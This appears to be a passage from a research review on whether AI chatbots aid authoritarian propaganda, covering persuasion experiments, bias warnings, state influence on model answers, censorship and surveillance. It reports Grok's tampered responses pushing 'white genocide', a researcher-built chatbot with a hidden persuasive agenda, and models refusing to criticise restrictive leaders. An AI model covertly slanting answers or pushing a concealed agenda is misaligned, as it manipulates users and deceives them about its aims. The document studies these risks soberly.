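Developers can also quickly change what a chatbot says without retraining it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Waight and colleagues report that xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised.

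As far as anyone knows, no government was involved in Grok's case, but a government with power over a developer could demand the same kind of change. The change to Grok failed as propaganda because it was so clumsy that users noticed at once. Velez and colleagues built a much more discreet chatbot with a hidden agenda, and it had very little effect. A slant that appears only when people ask about the subject might avoid both problems. Grok's case isn't evidence that users would usually catch tampering, because careful tampering wouldn't make the news. Repeated audits like Greene and Shapiro's have a better chance of finding it, at least in countries where researchers can publish the results.

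### Whether people believe a biased chatbot

A slanted answer can influence people even when they aren't looking for political advice. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI summaries of history shifted readers' opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes another experiment, in which people moved towards a biased model's views after a few exchanges, whatever their party.

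Telling people about the bias helps only partly. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held views that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds using only truthful claims. Some read a warning first. The table shows how far agreement with the mistaken view fell after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4.

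| Warning | Fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI may be biased, despite efforts to make it balanced | About 1.17 | About 2%, not distinguishable from zero |
| ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9 to 35%) |
| The same, plus its chief executive's links to the other party | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40%) |

In the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the general warning had almost no effect (0.017 SD), and even the strongest warning left nearly three-quarters of the persuasion intact. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, so they don't seem to have simply stopped listening. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, in Tech Policy Press, similarly reports little evidence that persuasion depended on the source being an AI, which suggests that it depends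 mostly on the content of the messages.

A different general warning did better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a model that mostly argued against their views on housing or other political subjects. Beforehand, they told some participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present only one side of an issue. They estimate that this warning cut the change in attitudes by 48% (37 to 60%), without a detectable fall in general trust in AI. When they also told participants which side the model would take, it made no detectable difference.

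The size of this reduction is less certain than the interval suggests. The warning reduced the change by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which implies a reduction of only about a quarter. This calculation weights the experiments and topics differently from the one behind the interval. The warning clearly helps, but it may not help much more than DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings did.

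The two general warnings may have worked differently because one described an accidental flaw that companies are trying to fix, while the other told people that someone might be using the AI to manipulate them. The topics also differed, and people may be more willing to resist persuasion on a political issue than on a question of economics.

Longer lessons may also protect people. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. It made them less likely to give in to persuasive AI. Neither their AI literacy scores nor their trust in AI explained the effect. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people familiar with how AI models work are harder to persuade, though they may differ from others in many ways.

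A state chatbot could therefore keep much of its influence even if everyone knew who controlled it. It might keep even more among the government's supporters. The American partisan warnings described the chatbot as favouring the other side, but a government's supporters would expect a state chatbot to favour theirs, as many of Putin's supporters expect of state television.

A government is unlikely to warn citizens about its own chatbot, but it could accuse a foreign chatbot it can't control of bias, to make them less likely to believe what the chatbot says about the government, or to ask. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, accusing ChatGPT of partisan bias made it about a quarter less persuasive, even though it had been instructed to be truthful. Participants also became slightly less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

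## What the cases share and what AI could add to a regime

How useful a persuasive chatbot would be to a government depends on how many people it reaches and what else they hear. The ten cases covered so far differ widely on both.

| Case | Who controlled the channel | Could the audience leave? | Could opponents answer? | Length of exposure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American campaigns | Neither party | Yes | Yes | Minutes per contact | Votes in general elections, by about 0.1 points |
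| German radio | Weimar government, then the Nazis | By switching off | Hardly | About a year, then five weeks | Nazi vote about 4 points lower, then about 3 points higher |
| Russian television, 1999 | The state, except for NTV | Yes | Yes, on NTV | Up to three months | Access to NTV cut the Kremlin party's vote by 8.9 points |
| Chinese state news | The state | Not during the experiment | No | Two minutes | Views on policies, by 0.2 to 0.3 SD, but not trust in the government |
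| Displays of strength in China, Turkey and Venezuela | The state | Not during the experiments | Partly in Turkey and Venezuela | Minutes | Stated willingness to protest fell 6 to 7 points, but hardly at all in Turkey in 2023 |
| Uncensored internet for Beijing students | The state, until researchers gave access | Yes | Yes, on foreign sites | 18 months | Almost nothing with access alone; with encouragement, trust in the government fell 1.6 points out of 10 |
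| Paid AI conversations | Researchers | Yes, but most stayed | No | About nine minutes | Views on policies, by about 9 to 13 points out of 100 |
| Hidden persuasion by a chatbot | Researchers | Yes, but they were paid to use it | Yes, elsewhere | Eight weeks | Views on basic income, by about 1 point out of 100 |
| Real influence campaigns using AI | Many competing outlets | Yes | Yes | Varied | More output and some wider reach; effect on opinion unknown |
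| Government influence on chatbots | State media, regulators and developers | Where rival chatbots exist | Sometimes | Years of published text | Chatbots' answers; effect on opinion unknown |

The effects can't be ranked because their units differ too much, and eight measured cases are too few for a statistical test. But the column on whether opponents could answer seems to match the results better than the other columns do. American campaigns face constant replies and have almost no effect. German radio before and after 1933, Chinese news items and paid AI conversations faced few or no replies, and all had clear effects. In Russia, the large effect came from the reply itself.

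### Control of the channel and quality of the message

Comparisons within a case are better evidence because fewer things vary at once. When the Nazis took over German radio in early 1933, the transmitters and audience stayed the same, but radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed. Changing the message without changing the channel has usually had less effect. AI-written articles on a Russian propaganda site were no more persuasive than the copied ones they replaced, and blunt slogans for ending zero-COVID worked about as well as medical evidence. Almost none of the features that American consultants recommend consistently predicted which advertisements would succeed.

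Quality mattered more in paid conversations, where AI had nearly three times the effect of ordinary online workers, though much of its lead came from writing more.

Theories of authoritarian media predict roughly this. *Authoritarian Propaganda* (Huang and Chen, 2026) reviews a model by the political economists Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman in which citizens judge a ruler's competence from their own living standards, official propaganda and independent media. In this model, propaganda works best when citizens lack other information. The paper also reviews a model by Scott Gehlbach and Konstantin Sonin in which people stop watching state media if they become too biased, and the government loses the audience that made controlling them valuable.

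Several results don't fit the idea that control is what matters:

- Alexei Navalny had no television channel, but his film cost Vladimir Putin votes, while a film promoted on state television had no overall effect.
- Students in Beijing got round state control for free and mostly ignored foreign news.
- Access to West German television seems to have made East Germans more content with their government.
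- Turkey's government dominated the media in 2023, but its propaganda no longer deterred opponents from protesting.

Experiments that paid people to talk with an AI are harder to classify. The conversations changed many opinions, even though the researchers had no influence over what participants read elsewhere. If being participants' only source for nine paid minutes counts as control of a channel, then almost any successful message involves such control, and the idea of control no longer predicts anything.

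A rule that fits more of the cases is that people change their minds when they pay attention to something new and nobody answers it. Control of the media keeps opponents from answering and keeps unwelcome facts scarce, so those facts are still new when they get out, but it doesn't make people pay attention. This rule was drawn from results already known, so it deserves less confidence than one that had predicted them. It also concerns persuasion and explains little about deterrence.

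### A rough estimate

A simple formula shows how much a round of AI persuasion might move average opinion in a whole country:

average shift = share of citizens reached × shift per person reached × share that lasts

All the inputs below are assumptions. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) puts the shift per person in the large British experiments at about 10 points on a 100-point scale. In one of those experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. In the first American experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% remained after five weeks (0.206 of the original 0.363 scale points). In the study with elite debaters, about 15% remained after five to ten months.

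| Share reached | Shift per person reached | Share that lasts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points | 40% | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 40% | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 15% | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 40% | 0.5 points |
| 5% | 13 points | 57% | 0.4 points |

Reach has the most room to grow. Reaching 50% of citizens instead of 5% would multiply the result by ten, while replacing a typical model with the best one tested would add perhaps a third. A government's influence would therefore depend more on whether people will discuss politics with its chatbot than on how well the chatbot argues.

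The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues provides a test of the formula. An open conversation moved opinions by about 12 points, and the hidden instruction led the chatbot to mention basic income to 60% of the people assigned to it. If 40% of the effect lasted, the formula predicts 12 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.9 points. The measured effect was about 1.2 points, and the top of its interval was about 2.4. The prediction was too high mainly because a passing remark persuades less than a conversation. The formula's input for persuasive effect should therefore come from the kind of message people will actually receive.

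Repetition may be the most important thing the formula leaves out. Suppose half of all citizens had a persuasive conversation every month, and 15% of each conversation's effect lasted at least ten months. If the effects simply added up, ten rounds would leave at least 7.5 points. If each conversation only restored what the last one had lost, the total a month after the latest round would stay at 2 points. Nobody has properly tested which of these happens. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot mentioned its subject only about twice per person. Evidence from Chinese state media suggests that later messages add less on familiar subjects, but the effects of a childhood under the Nazis seem to have lasted half a century.

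The formula leaves out rival messages, which would usually reduce the effect. It also assumes that the people a government reaches are as easy to persuade as study participants.

Social influence could work in either direction. People might pass on what a chatbot told them, although news of censored events spread poorly even between roommates in Beijing. More importantly, the formula includes only changes in people's own opinions. Huang and Chen's definition of propaganda also covers attempts to change what people think others believe. Large numbers of fake supporters could keep citizens from protesting even if the average shift in the formula stayed at zero.

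### A closed autocracy full of propaganda

Suppose a one-party state gets half its citizens to discuss an official subject with an approved chatbot. On a familiar subject, each conversation might shift opinion no more than the texts about Chinese foreign aid did, which was about 0.1 SD, or 2.5 points if the standard deviation is 25. If 40% of that shift lasts, average opinion across all citizens moves by 0.5 points. On a new subject, such as a sudden war, a shift of 10 points per person might be realistic, and under the same assumptions the average would move by 2 points.

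The state can already achieve part of this without AI by announcing a new policy on television. On the same assumption about the standard deviation, a two-minute Chinese news item moved views on related policies by roughly 5 to 7.5 points. A chatbot might do somewhat better per person, but its greater advantage could be reaching people who avoid official news. They might ask it for help with homework or a recipe, though a sentence about the party slipped into the answer would probably have little effect.

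Such a state probably has more to gain from AI in censorship, where the task is to keep a few facts and calls to gather from spreading. However, Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study that describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which repression makes people hide what they think, so the data used to train a censoring AI contain less useful information. In the study's experiment with Chinese data, AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been heavier. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people revealed what they thought, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

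This result predates today's models, which are trained on much more than one country's censored posts. They may have less of this problem, but they could still miss a new pun or symbol when it matters. During the protests of November 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper, which had no forbidden words for censors to find.

AI could also make propaganda less useful within the government. Huang and Chen describe research on "upward" propaganda, in which officials produce messages partly to show their superiors that they are loyal and competent. If a language model writes the slogans, superiors learn less from them about the official who submitted them.

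### An electoral autocracy with a live opposition

Where opposition parties can win, small shifts matter more, but opponents can reply. If the ruling party reached 10% of voters and moved each by 5 points, about the effect of one chatbot in the Canadian and Polish experiments, and 40% of that effect lasted, the average shift across all voters would be 0.2 points. An opposition that reached half as many people with an equally good model would cut the net gain to 0.1 points.

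Olejnik warns in *Weaponising AI* (2026) that AI may well decide close elections, because it allows cheap persuasion in any language at any hour, possibly from a single laptop. But he also expects every party to have the same tools soon, which would give the advantage to whoever uses them best. An extra tenth of a point could decide a very close race, as could bad weather. Judging by NTV's effect in 1999, a ruling party in such a race would gain far more from taking over a popular television station than from arguing with voters one at a time.

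Dominating the media doesn't guarantee victory either. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, write that Hungary's opposition unseated a powerful incumbent partly because people exposed corruption and opened channels outside the state-controlled media. As with Navalny's film, the damaging information was presumably new to many voters. But this is only one election, and voters may have had other reasons to want a change.

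The greater danger in such countries may be that AI helps the government end political competition altogether. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that China spent decades building networks of local officials and informants before it added digital surveillance. A government without those networks can now buy much of the technology as a package. The paper therefore argues that AI helps countries that are becoming autocratic more than it helps established autocracies. That seems plausible, but the argument is about surveillance, and AI could still be of little use for persuading people.

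### An elected government that captures an assistant

Suppose an elected government gains control over a popular chatbot, for example by threatening its developer's contracts. If the chatbot made only passing remarks, the eight-week experiment gives a direct estimate of the shift among its users, about 1.2 points. If half the population used it, the average shift across the country would be about 0.6 points.

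The government could instead slant answers only when people ask about politics. If the subject came up at random, about 28% of users would discuss an election at least once in 65 conversations. In the side test on social media, a one-sided chatbot moved people's views by 0.17 SD, or about 6 points if answers were as widely spread as those on basic income. About 60% of that effect remained after three weeks. The average shift would be about 1 point among users (0.28 × 6 × 0.6) and half a point across the country.

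That estimate probably assumes the chatbot reaches too many people, though its slant could matter more in minor contests. The government could also have the chatbot omit a scandal, and none of the experiments measured the effect of such an omission.

This strategy faces more limits than it would in a closed autocracy, because users could switch to another chatbot and outside researchers could publish audits. Velez and colleagues add that open persuasion is easier to regulate than hidden persuasion, but this helps little when the government doing the persuading also controls the regulator.

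An elected government would also depend on officials and engineers to keep the arrangement secret. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they do. AI can combine scattered records on officials and help leaders find those they consider disloyal. That could make leaks less likely, and leaks are one of the main ways the public would learn about a captured chatbot.

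A government might benefit from chatbots that refuse to criticise it, even if it doesn't control them. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study that found major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world.

### Replacing staff and becoming the default source

Those who think AI favours autocrats often point to uses other than persuasion. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, starts from the old problem that rulers need propagandists, censors and police, but capable subordinates are also the most dangerous. Rulers therefore tend to choose loyalty over competence, and the state works badly as a result. AI could help rulers monitor their subordinates or replace them.

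*The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) gives an example from Russian television. In March 2022, the Channel One editor Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. Two years later Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were AI-generated. "These anchors don't need a salary or insurance", she added, and nobody would arrest them or search their homes.

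An artificial presenter probably persuades viewers no better than a human one, but it can't refuse to read a script or interrupt the news. If control of the channel matters more than the quality of the message, a regime could gain more from securing that control than from improving its propaganda. The formula doesn't count this benefit because it measures only what a campaign adds. But replacing presenters wouldn't have stopped Ovsyannikova, who was an editor.

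Monitoring also has limits. China's "Zero Trust" system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky reports that local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

The other argument is that chatbots could become people's first source of information. A government that influenced the chatbots' answers would then reach almost everyone without having to attract an audience. In *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, Zuckerman worries that state media already shape these answers through the text that models learn from. He highlights Waight and colleagues' finding that the slant towards China's government also appeared in Japanese and Korean, which share written characters with Chinese.

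If chatbots did become the default source, that would overcome the main weakness of AI persuasion, its low reach. It would not guarantee that each person's views changed much, and people who asked only about the weather still wouldn't hear about the party. Despite their reassuring results on Kremlin claims, Greene and Shapiro call for better tools to track how the risk of chatbots spreading propaganda changes over time.

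### Attention, false alarms and dependence on engineers

Simon thinks that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. In an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he says that people are sceptical of political messages in general and find reasons to discount information from sources they dislike. He expects them to treat chatbots the same way.

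The eight-week experiment and the low response to campaign texts both support his point about attention. His point about distrust is weaker outside the democracies he writes about. Many of Putin's supporters trust state television even though they know who controls it, and distrust may not hurt a government that only wants acquiescence.

Carrozza and colleagues make a related argument about China, where recorded protests have continued to rise despite some of the world's most advanced surveillance. They suggest that visible surveillance and censorship may reduce trust in institutions and so add to the discontent they are meant to contain. But they acknowledge that there might have been even more protests without the surveillance, so the rise doesn't show that it failed. Feldstein and Joshi find that average digital repression across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025 on their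 measure, and they consider AI a big factor. But the measure includes internet shutdowns, which don't require AI, and many other things changed in those years, so the increase doesn't show how much AI contributed.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that better technology can't remove the trade-off between catching threats and flagging innocent people. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can act on every alert and create new grievances, or raise the threshold and miss some of the ten. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection and that local officials manipulate the data they send to their superiors.

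This is a strong argument against predicting who will become a dissident. It applies less to censorship, because wrongly deleting a post harms a government much less than wrongly arresting someone, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can filter content with predictable cues. Lian (2026) adds in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance doesn't guarantee enforcement, since the people who carry out repression can still shirk or defect. A regime can delete posts without these people, but it needs them for its displays of strength to frighten anyone.

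Activists can also use AI, as *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* emphasises. That matters most where they can still reach an audience.

Gunitsky himself doubts that rulers can escape their dependence on other people. Engineers have to build and maintain the AI, and a ruler who can't evaluate their work might not notice if they delayed a warning or changed what the system censors. They are also hard to replace. When technology workers began leaving Russia in 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and exemptions from military service. Countries that can't build advanced models must rent them from abroad, and a foreign government can cut off access. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month.

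These risks are serious for a ruler who wants AI to run half the civil service, but smaller for one who only wants propaganda and censorship, which don't require the best models. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment ran mainly on a DeepSeek model that anyone can download. Once a government has downloaded a model, it can keep using it whatever the developer decides.
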